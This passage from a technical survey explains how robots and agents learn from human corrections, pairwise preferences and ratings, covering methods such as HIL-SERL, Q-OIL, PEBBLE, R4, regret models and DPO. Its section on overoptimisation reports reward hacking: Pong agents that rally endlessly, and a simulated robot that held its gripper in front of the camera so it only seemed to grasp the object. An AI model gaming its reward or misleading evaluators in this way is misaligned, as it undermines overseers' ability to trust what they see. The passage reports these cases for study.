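|---|---|---|---|---|
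| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Most of the benefit disappears when takeovers happen at random, which supports the idea that their timing carries information. On the hopping task, however, the agent still scored 75 with random takeovers, so timing can't explain all of its success. The simulated experts were also unusual in that they acted badly but recognised mistakes well. When Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate, the agent performed worse.

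A real robot arm supervised by a person learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It reached a 100% success rate after 20 minutes, including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds of practice.

This reward depends entirely on what the person objects to. If the owner takes over only at the rug, then route B, route C and waiting in the hallway all earn 0. The reward favors B only if she also takes over when the robot waits too long or makes a long detour.

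### Adding corrections to reinforcement learning data

A reward for completing the task removes this ambiguity. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines such a reward with demonstrations and takeovers. An image classifier can supply the reward by recognising when the robot has succeeded.

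The software stores every step in a replay buffer and copies the human's corrections into a second buffer, which also holds the demonstrations. Each training batch draws half its examples from each buffer, so human actions make up at least half of the training examples even if a person controls the robot only 5% of the time. The agent learns the value of these actions from the task reward, so it can learn to avoid repeating a correction that led to failure.

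Researchers still use this design as a baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares it with newer methods on five tasks for a real robot arm, including precision assembly and handling deformable objects. Each task starts with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person then makes corrections with a 3D mouse.

### A push as evidence about the reward

People can also correct a robot arm by pushing it. A conventional *impedance controller* yields to the push but then returns to its original path, so the person has to push again next time. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed that the robot instead treat the push as evidence that its reward is wrong.

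The robot first converts the push into a complete trajectory $\tau_H$, by bending the rest of its planned trajectory $\tau_R$ smoothly in the direction of the push. It then compares the feature totals $f$ of the two trajectories and adjusts its reward weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left(f(\tau_H) - f(\tau_R)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The update resembles the maximum-entropy gradient but uses the robot's current plan instead of the average over all trajectories, which makes it fast enough to run while the arm is moving.

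Suppose the delivery robot starts with $w = 0$ and plans to take route A, and the owner pushes it onto route B. Route B has one fewer rug step, so with $\alpha = 1$ the reward for a rug step changes from 0 to −1, and $w$ becomes 1. The returns are now −4 for A and −5 for B, so the robot still plans to take A on its next trip. A second push makes the returns equal, and a third raises $w$ to 3, after which the robot takes B without help. The owner then has no reason to push again, so the estimate stays at 3 whether her true $w$ is 4 or 40.

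This calculation assumes that the robot already knows the penalty for each step. If the robot learns the step weight too, the first push changes that weight from −1 to +1, because route B has two more steps than A. The three routes then have returns of 2, 5 and 7, and the robot takes C, the longest. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) calls this *unintended learning* and tries to limit it by updating only one feature per correction. Choosing the right feature is hard. In the rug example, the push changed the step count by two and the rug count by one, so a robot that updated the feature that changed most would update the wrong one.

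In user studies with a seven-jointed arm, people spent less time and effort correcting a robot that learned from their corrections than one that used an impedance controller, and the resulting trajectories were better. The one-feature rule had mixed results. When only one weight was wrong at the start, the rule protected the correct weights but slowed the correction of the wrong one.

A single push may also show only part of what a person wants. The owner might push the robot north, off the path that leads to the rug, and then east towards the destination. The first push on its own looks like a pointless detour. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore infers the weights from the whole sequence of pushes.

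### When people take over, and how well they correct

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined how people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The researchers used separately trained reference agents to estimate how good each action was.

Just before a person took over, the robot's actions compared about as well with the best available action as they did at other times, but its progress over the last several steps had stalled or reversed. People therefore seem to react to a lack of progress rather than to a single bad action. This makes it harder to interpret the times when they don't intervene, because they may tolerate several poor actions before stepping in.

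The participants' corrections were often poor. After a typical corrective action, the reference agent would have needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish the task as after the best action. For demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. About 30% of the corrections left the robot further from its goal than before. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

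These estimates may be too harsh. The interface didn't let participants rotate the gripper, and someone who planned to grasp an object from a different side than the reference agent could look worse than she was. The finding about timing also leaves much unexplained. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the moments when people were intervening, but people were intervening in only 17.5% of the moments it flagged. A rule based on single bad actions did worse, at 45% and 11%.

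### Tight and loose constraints

An agent can learn from flawed corrections if it can identify the reliable parts. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure how consistent the corrections are. Their method starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. This network stays fixed, and a small policy learns to adjust the network's actions.

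A separate model learns to predict how a person would correct each proposal. For every dimension $i$ of the action, such as the movement of one joint, it predicts the corrected value $\hat a_i$ and the spread $\sigma_i$ of human corrections around it. The policy maximises the task reward while training pushes it to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

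where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Suppose there are two joints with spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. A deviation of 0.1 in the first joint gives 0.5 and breaks the constraint. The same deviation in the second gives only 0.06, so the policy is free to look for something better there. In the phone-charging data, the spread did in fact differ by a factor of about three between joints.

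Zhao and colleagues gave each method 90 episodes per task on a real robot and 45 in simulation. RLT also learns from human corrections but treats all dimensions the same, while DSRL doesn't use corrections.

| Task | Pretrained model | RLT | DSRL | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 93% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 13% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 32% | 90% |
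| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 30% | 90% |

RLT reached 97% success on the charger task with about three times as much practice as BEE, so part of BEE's advantage is speed. DAgger lowered the pretrained model's success rate on this task from 90% to 63%. HIL-SERL failed completely on the snack and bowl tasks, even though a person controlled the robot more than 90% of the time. But it had to learn its policy from scratch, so this result is weak evidence of how well it uses corrections.

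The method assumes that consistent corrections are good ones. If the owner always steers the robot onto route C, her corrections are consistent, and the resulting tight constraint makes it harder for the robot to discover route B.

### Learning which recoveries went well

*ROVE* (2026) studies a humanoid robot with human-like hands. When the robot is about to fail, an operator in motion-capture equipment matches its posture and takes control. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before helping, so *ROVE* separates this adaptation phase from the recovery that follows.

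The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 500 for failing or needing a rescue. The rescue penalty comes at the end of the adaptation phase, so it lowers the value of the states that led to the rescue and those during the operator's hesitation, but not those during the recovery. In a test on one task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced the success rate from 65% to 50%.

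ROVE then trains a value function that gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose half the recoveries from a certain state have a return of −20 and half have −100. An ordinary average would be −60. ROVE gives errors below the good outcome a weight of 0.7 and errors above the bad outcome a weight of 0.3, so the estimate $v$ satisfies

$$0.7\,(-20 - v) = 0.3\,(v + 100)$$

which gives $v = -44$. The policy learns to distinguish actions with a high estimated advantage from the rest, and favours them when it acts. The value function also learns from videos of people doing the task themselves, since it needs no robot actions.

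Over three rounds of practice and intervention, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied all the operators' actions, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone. The tests had only 20 and 30 trials per policy, respectively. The optimistic estimate also doesn't separate skill from luck. If chance alone decides whether a recovery returns −20 or −100, the correct value is −60, and −44 is too high.

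### Bonuses for exploring where people steer

Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus $b$ to the reward for every action a person takes during an intervention. It also imitates these actions, but with a low weight. As the robot improves and people intervene less, a shrinking share of the data carries the bonus.

A simple bonus would backfire. If the owner rescues the robot whenever it rolls onto the rug, rolling onto the rug leads to bonuses, so its value rises and the robot learns to do it more often. Q-OIL avoids this with two value functions, trained towards the targets

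$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{human acted}] + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The policy maximises $Q_{\text{opt}}$. The training targets for both value functions use $Q_{\text{task}}$ to estimate future value, so the bonus raises the value of the owner's steering but not of the mistake before it. In simulation, performance was stable over a 50-fold range of bonuses, while a version with a single value function got worse as the bonus grew.

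When four people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL did better than HG-DAgger, RLIF and HIL-SERL. RLIF and HIL-SERL learned almost nothing within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. In tests on a real robot arm, the tasks were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50% higher than the other methods on these tasks and needed almost 30% less human effort.

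Q-OIL was also used to improve a pretrained model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. It succeeded in 50% of attempts at putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket and 70% of attempts at pouring coffee beans. Reinforcement learning that copied corrections but gave no bonus succeeded in 0% and 30%, respectively. The pouring result comes from only ten attempts per method.

### The cost of watching

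These studies measure human effort by how often people intervene, which leaves out the time they spend watching. In ROVE's toaster task, the operator controlled the robot for 4.5% of the time, or less than three minutes in an hour, but someone had to watch the whole time. A person could have recorded nearly an hour of demonstrations in that same hour.

The trade is worthwhile if those three minutes cover situations that demonstrations miss. ROVE offers some evidence that they do. Additional demonstrations also improved the humanoid's success rate, but the resulting policies rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On BEE's snack task, a model already trained on at least 200 demonstrations went from 0% to 85% success after 90 episodes of practice with corrections. The saving was smaller for the cloth, where a person controlled the robot for 65% of the training time.

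A robot that calls for help could reduce the need for a person to watch it. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same driving data and recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the expert took over. They used the average disagreement over the last quarter of these takeovers as a threshold for risk. In simulation, collisions were 12 times as frequent when the car started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in situations below it. But an alarm based on disagreement misses mistakes on which all the networks agree. Kelly and colleagues also warn that their method isn't suitable for tasks where people can't recognise danger and react in time.

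Another way to save human attention is to learn more from each correction. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the person who corrects the robot also gives a short explanation, such as "avoid colliding with the steam handle". A vision-language model turns the explanation into a rule with a cost, and the software uses the recording to check that this cost is higher just before the takeover than during the correction. When the rule applies, the robot picks the proposed action with the lowest predicted cost.

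A rule learned from one correction prevented the collision in all ten new scenes where the researchers steered the robot towards the handle. On the full task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, the robot succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, compared with 28% for a version of HG-DAgger. The rules can only describe where things are and how they move, so they can't express a correction such as "grip the cup less tightly".

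## Learning a reward from choices between pairs of trajectories

A person who corrects a robot has to watch it constantly and be able to steer it, but comparing two recordings of the robot requires neither. The owner of the delivery robot could watch two short clips at her convenience and press a key for the better one, even if she has never driven the robot.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for asking people to compare trajectories. People often can't demonstrate what they want from a robot arm with many joints or a car in an aggressive manoeuvre, and they find it hard to assign a numerical reward to a trajectory. But each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so much of the research has tried to reduce the number needed.

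### From ranked policies to video clips

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described an early version, called "preference-based policy learning", in 2011. Their robot demonstrated a candidate policy, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. The robot used these rankings to estimate how good any policy was, then used the estimate to build the next candidate. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked for comparisons of trajectory segments instead. They assumed the reward measured the distance to an unknown target policy, and tested their method only on simulated answers.

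These methods relied on features that a programmer had chosen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the features with neural networks and asked people to compare clips of 1 to 2 seconds. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, which had asked about whole trajectories, in less than ten times as much human time.

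### The Bradley-Terry reward model

The algorithm runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves it using the rewards $\hat r(s,a)$ that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
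3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

The third process needs a formula that connects rewards to answers. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. The probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

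This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta$ absorbed into the reward. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Other models of preference drop the assumption that people add up rewards.

Training minimises the log loss of these predictions, as in behaviour cloning. If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the left clip and 1 for the right, the model gives "left" a probability of 0.73, so the answer "right" would change the model more than "left" would. A tie counts as half an answer for each side, and the software discards "can't tell" answers. Because each answer compares whole clips, the model can learn which moments were good only from many clips that have some kinds of moments in common.

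Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons identify only differences in reward. For example, adding 5 to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from all tasks, because ending an episode when the robot falls over would give the agent information about the goal that no person had provided.

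They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is far better.

### What a hundred comparisons say about the rug

Suppose people compare the delivery robot's routes A and B 100 times and choose B in 88 cases. Route B's return is higher by $w - 2$, so with $\beta = 1$ the best fit satisfies

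$$w - 2 = \log\frac{88}{12} \approx 1.99$$

which gives $w \approx 4$. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 4.6. That is precise enough to choose between A and B, but not between A and C if a trolley blocks B.

Comparing A with C would have been more informative. With $w = 4$, people would choose each about half the time, and 100 answers would narrow the interval to between 3.6 and 4.4. Neither B nor C crosses the rug, so comparing them shows nothing about $w$. It can show how reliable people are, though, because C is already known to take two more steps. If people chose B over C 88 times in 100, that would support $\beta = 1$.

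The estimate of $w$ also depends on the assumed rate of random answers. If people press a random key 10% of the time, a choice rate of 0.88 means they choose B about 92% of the time when they pay attention. The estimate then rises to about 4.5, and a robot that can't take B will choose C.

### Results with simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent never received the true reward, which the researchers used to measure its performance. Most of the human answers came from contractors, who read a short description of each task and were told to pick the clip in which better things happened. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. An average answer took 3 to 5 seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers also trained agents on simulated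 answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, as a good shaping reward does. Human answers were typically 50% to 100% as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task. They were clearly better for Ant, a four-legged robot. People were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this guided the agent better than the bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward.

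The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. On most games, human answers worked about as well as simulated ones, or slightly worse. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on simulated answers improved a lot but never matched those trained on the true reward. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of this game are hard to judge. But in the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the true reward with the same type of learning algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, whereas people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

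The method also taught behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300 comparisons. The researchers gave the feedback for both behaviours themselves. Each benchmark result with human answers comes from a single training run, so the differences between results with human and simulated answers are uncertain.

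People needed some time to understand even the shortest clip, so longer clips were more useful per question, although less useful per frame. With single frames instead of clips, the researchers would have needed far more comparisons to get the same result in the robotics tasks. Clips made labelling cheap enough that it no longer far exceeded the other costs. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing time for one Atari run.

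### Choosing questions

An algorithm can learn from fewer labels by asking only informative questions. Sadigh and colleagues keep a probability distribution over the weights of a reward function and construct the pair of trajectories whose comparison should remove the most *volume*, or rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. Suppose the owner never makes mistakes and $w$ is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 7. Comparing A and B separates 1 from the other values, so it may rule out only one value. Comparing A and C rules out two whatever she answers. In a driving simulation, the method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

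Even if the robot is completely unsure how a person will answer, it can learn almost nothing from the answer if the person is unsure too. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) therefore accounts for how easily a person can answer. One way is to measure *information gain*, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward.

For example, suppose the robot thinks $w$ can only be 0 or 8, assigns the two values equal probability, and uses $\beta = 1$. If it asks about A and C, it can't predict the answer, but the owner will pick the better route with probability 0.98 whichever value is correct. Her answer gives 0.87 bits of information about $w$. If it instead asks about two routes whose returns differ by only 0.4, with one better if $w = 0$ and the other better if $w = 8$, it still can't predict the answer. But the owner will pick the better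 route only 60% of the time, so her answer gives less than 0.03 bits.

These calculations are manageable for a reward with a few weights, but not for a neural network. Christiano and colleagues used a rough substitute, choosing the pairs on which their three reward models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When the software searches all past experience for disagreement, it often selects segments that the current policy would no longer produce. In a simple navigation task, most of the selected segments lay outside the distribution of states the policy visited. The answers about these segments may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help an agent that no longer visited those states.

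The QPA method picks segments at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also draws half of the agent's training examples from this recent experience, so that the agent learns most where the reward model is most accurate. On six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, QPA did better than two methods that select by disagreement, although it used only one reward model. Taking 20% or 50% of the questions from older experience made QPA perform worse. But a reward model fitted to the current policy needs new answers as the policy changes, and on some tasks the agent stopped improving after the questions ended.

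### Better first questions and reusable experience

At the start of training there is nothing useful to ask about, because an untrained robot only twitches and falls over. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the agent explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase it earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \|s - s^{k}\|$$

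where $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state in its past experience. The first clips then show a variety of movements that a person can compare.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, because the reward model keeps changing and old steps would have outdated rewards. PEBBLE stores all steps in a replay buffer and recalculates their rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the agent needs much less new experience.

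With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer learning algorithm did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. When the researchers answered the questions themselves, a one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward could get the maximum score by walking on one leg, but it learned to use both legs when trained on 200 human comparisons instead.

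Most of the evidence for PEBBLE and all of the benchmark results for QPA come from simulated answers that are never wrong. This is common in the field. A review by Muslimani and Taylor found that fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms published from 2012 to 2024 had been tested with people other than the researchers themselves.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

If both clips show the robot driving into a wall, the owner can say that they are equally good, but not that both are terrible. She could say so by rating each clip as, for example, "bad", "neutral" or "good", and she would have to watch only one clip per rating.

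An earlier method by White and colleagues (2024) assigned each rating a fixed range of returns and pushed the predicted returns towards the middle of the range. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the ratings. Their algorithm, R4, repeats the following steps:

1. Draw one trajectory from each rating class.
2. Calculate the return that the reward model predicts for each of them, and rank the trajectories by these returns, starting from 0 for the lowest.
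3. Adjust the reward model to reduce the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. R4 replaces them with "soft" ranks that change gradually with the predicted returns.

Suppose the owner rates route A "bad" (0), C "neutral" (1) and B "good" (2). A robot that assumes $w = 0$ gives A, B and C the ranks 2, 1 and 0, for a loss of $(4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2$. The loss falls to 0.67 at $w = 3$ and is zero for every $w$ above 4. Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no mistakes and the model can represent the true reward, the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly those that rank every higher-rated trajectory above every lower-rated one. The robot therefore can't learn from ratings alone whether $w$ is 5 or 50.

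With simulated feedback, R4 reached significantly higher final returns than PEBBLE, QPA and two other methods on four of six robotics tasks. One rating was counted as equal to one comparison, although a person would have to watch two clips to make a comparison. R4 also used its own schedule for requesting feedback and way of choosing clips, so its advantage may not come from ratings alone.

Kharyal and colleagues then asked eight people to rate 100 short clips for one or both of two simulated robots. The participants used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4 still learned faster and reached higher returns than White and colleagues' method on both tasks. Participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But none of them compared clips, so the study doesn't show that ratings are easier or more useful than comparisons.

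Other evidence on this question conflicts. According to Kharyal and colleagues, White's team found that people needed less mental effort to give ratings than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores. They also trained reward models on the true reward of each clip, and in the robotics tasks this worked much worse than training on comparisons. They attributed this to the rewards varying widely in size, which makes exact numbers hard to predict. Ratings avoid that difficulty because they use only a few ordered classes, so these results count less against ratings than against numerical scores.

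### When the agent optimises the learned reward too well

A reward model is most accurate for behaviour like that in its training clips. As the agent searches for higher predicted rewards, it may learn behaviour that the model overrates. Researchers call this form of reward hacking *overoptimisation*.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start and then froze the reward model, some agents in the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. If people compare clips throughout training, they can see the new behaviour and mark it down. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found similar failures when a new agent trained from scratch on a frozen reward model. The agent's predicted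 reward rose while its game score collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements were too expensive for this purpose, a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human and labelled comparisons for training smaller reward models. When a language model optimised one of the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started, the gold score followed the curves

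$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The first is for generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward, and the second is for reinforcement learning. Each has its own constants $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, for example, the first curve peaks at $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$. Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally raised the peak.

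The usual precaution, which OpenAI also took in training InstructGPT, is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues write the objective for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective but needs no separate reward model.

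Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy takes each route a third of the time, and the reward model correctly predicts $-7$ for A and $-5$ for B but wrongly predicts $-1$ for C. With $\tau = 1$, the robot takes C 98% of the time. With $\tau = 10$, it takes C only 45% of the time, but it also takes B only 30% of the time. The penalty limits both the damage from the model's error and the benefit from its correct predictions. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so its effect resembled that of stopping training early.

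Another remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeating this over several rounds on a benchmark with simulated feedback. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

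New comparisons don't help if people misjudge what they see. OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the work with Christiano describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The reward model had correctly learned what the evaluators preferred, but they couldn't judge depth from the video. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so people could see how far the gripper was from the object.

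## How people compare trajectories, and learning without a reward model

Even people who see two clips clearly may not choose between them as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The formula adds up the rewards within each clip and predicts that people tend to pick the higher total. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this total the *partial return* and argue that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done.

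### Two clips with the same cost

Suppose the delivery robot has taken two steps along route B and stands just north of the rug, three steps from the destination. In one clip it takes two more steps along the route and ends one step from the destination. In another it goes back to the start, five steps from the destination. Each clip has two steps and no rug, so both have a partial return of $-2$. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that people choose between them at random, but almost anyone would pick the first.

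Regret measures the difference. If a star marks values under the best policy, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right) = -\sum_t \mathrm{Adv}^*(s_t,a_t)$$

A clip's regret is zero if every action is optimal, and positive otherwise. When actions have predictable outcomes, the values of the states in the middle cancel, so regret equals the value of the first state minus the sum of the partial return and the value of the last state. The first clip has a regret of $-3 - (-2 - 1) = 0$ and the second a regret of $-3 - (-2 - 5) = 4$. The regret model applies the Boltzmann formula to negative regret, so with $\beta = 1$ it predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

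The two models agree about complete trips from the same start if outcomes aren't random. When $w = 4$, routes A, B and C have regrets of 2, 0 and 2, which differ by as much as the routes' returns do. The models disagree about short clips, which most preference-based algorithms show people.

The partial return and regret models also make different predictions when luck affects the outcome. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision, so the regret model predicts that people will rate it lower. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their instructions. Their regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

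### Which model fits people better

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a van making deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move took away 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed this by a point. The van earned 50 points at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. Participants saw the points as amounts of money and learned the rules in practice games. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

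The regret model predicted comparisons not used for fitting better than the partial return model did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The average log loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 to about 54%. The researchers had designed the game so that bad moves were obvious but the best move was often hard to find, which violates one of the regret model's assumptions.

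A more specific test supports the regret model's main idea. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more.

The researchers then fitted a reward to subsets of the comparisons and calculated the best policy for that reward. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always led to nearly optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model reached that level more often. The researchers had collected some of the data to help the partial-return model. Without that data, it did worse than random driving. The study used one simple game whose exact reward the participants knew, so it can't show how people judge a backflip or an essay.

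Regret is also harder to compute, because a clip's regret under a candidate reward depends on the best policy for that reward, and the candidate changes at every training step. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task each time by approximating with the values of a fixed set of policies. This worked for rewards that were weighted sums of known features.

### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

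If people's choices reflect regret, most preference-based algorithms have used the wrong model of those choices, yet many of them work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. These algorithms fit a number to each step so that the totals explain people's choices. If people compare regret, the numbers that fit are the optimal advantages $\mathrm{Adv}^*(s,a)$, even though the programmer calls them rewards.

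An agent that treats the exact advantages as rewards still learns the right behaviour. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so the agent gets the highest possible return, 0, only by always choosing a best action. Shaping with the ideal potential $V^*$ produces these same rewards, which penalise each mistake immediately. In simulated grid tasks, Q-learning learned faster from advantages fitted to preferences than from the true reward.

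Comparisons of equally long clips don't reveal a constant added to every step, so fitted advantages can all be wrong by the same amount. Suppose they are all 1.5 too high. A correct step then earns 1.5 and a step back earns $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$, so the robot gains 1 each time it goes back and forth and never delivers the parcel. If they are all 1.5 too low, route A earns $-2 - 4.5 = -6.5$ and route B earns $-7.5$, so the robot crosses the rug to finish sooner. A robot that takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state avoids both mistakes, because the constant doesn't change how the actions rank.

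Knox and colleagues reduced the error by extending clips past the end of the task with extra steps that earn 0. A clip in which the robot arrives early then contains fewer ordinary steps than the other clip, so comparing the two gives evidence about the constant. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks.

Treating the learned advantage as a reward gave a different result from taking the highest-valued action in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. Knox and colleagues predicted which method would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total reward, and they were right in 73 of those 75. The regret model generated all the preferences in this follow-up, so the results show that the mistake can be harmless, but not that it explains the success of any particular system trained on human answers.

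The same idea suggests another way to interpret chatbot training. Developers usually fit a scoring model to comparisons of single answers, treat the score as a reward, and maximise it one answer at a time, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since the benefits of a good answer may come several turns later. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those later effects, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct.

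### Direct preference optimisation

An agent with an accurate advantage function doesn't need reinforcement learning to find a policy. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also avoids reinforcement learning but starts from the usual assumption about rewards. It trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

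Liu and colleagues derive it from the objective that developers use with a reward model, the expected reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. For each prompt $x$, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

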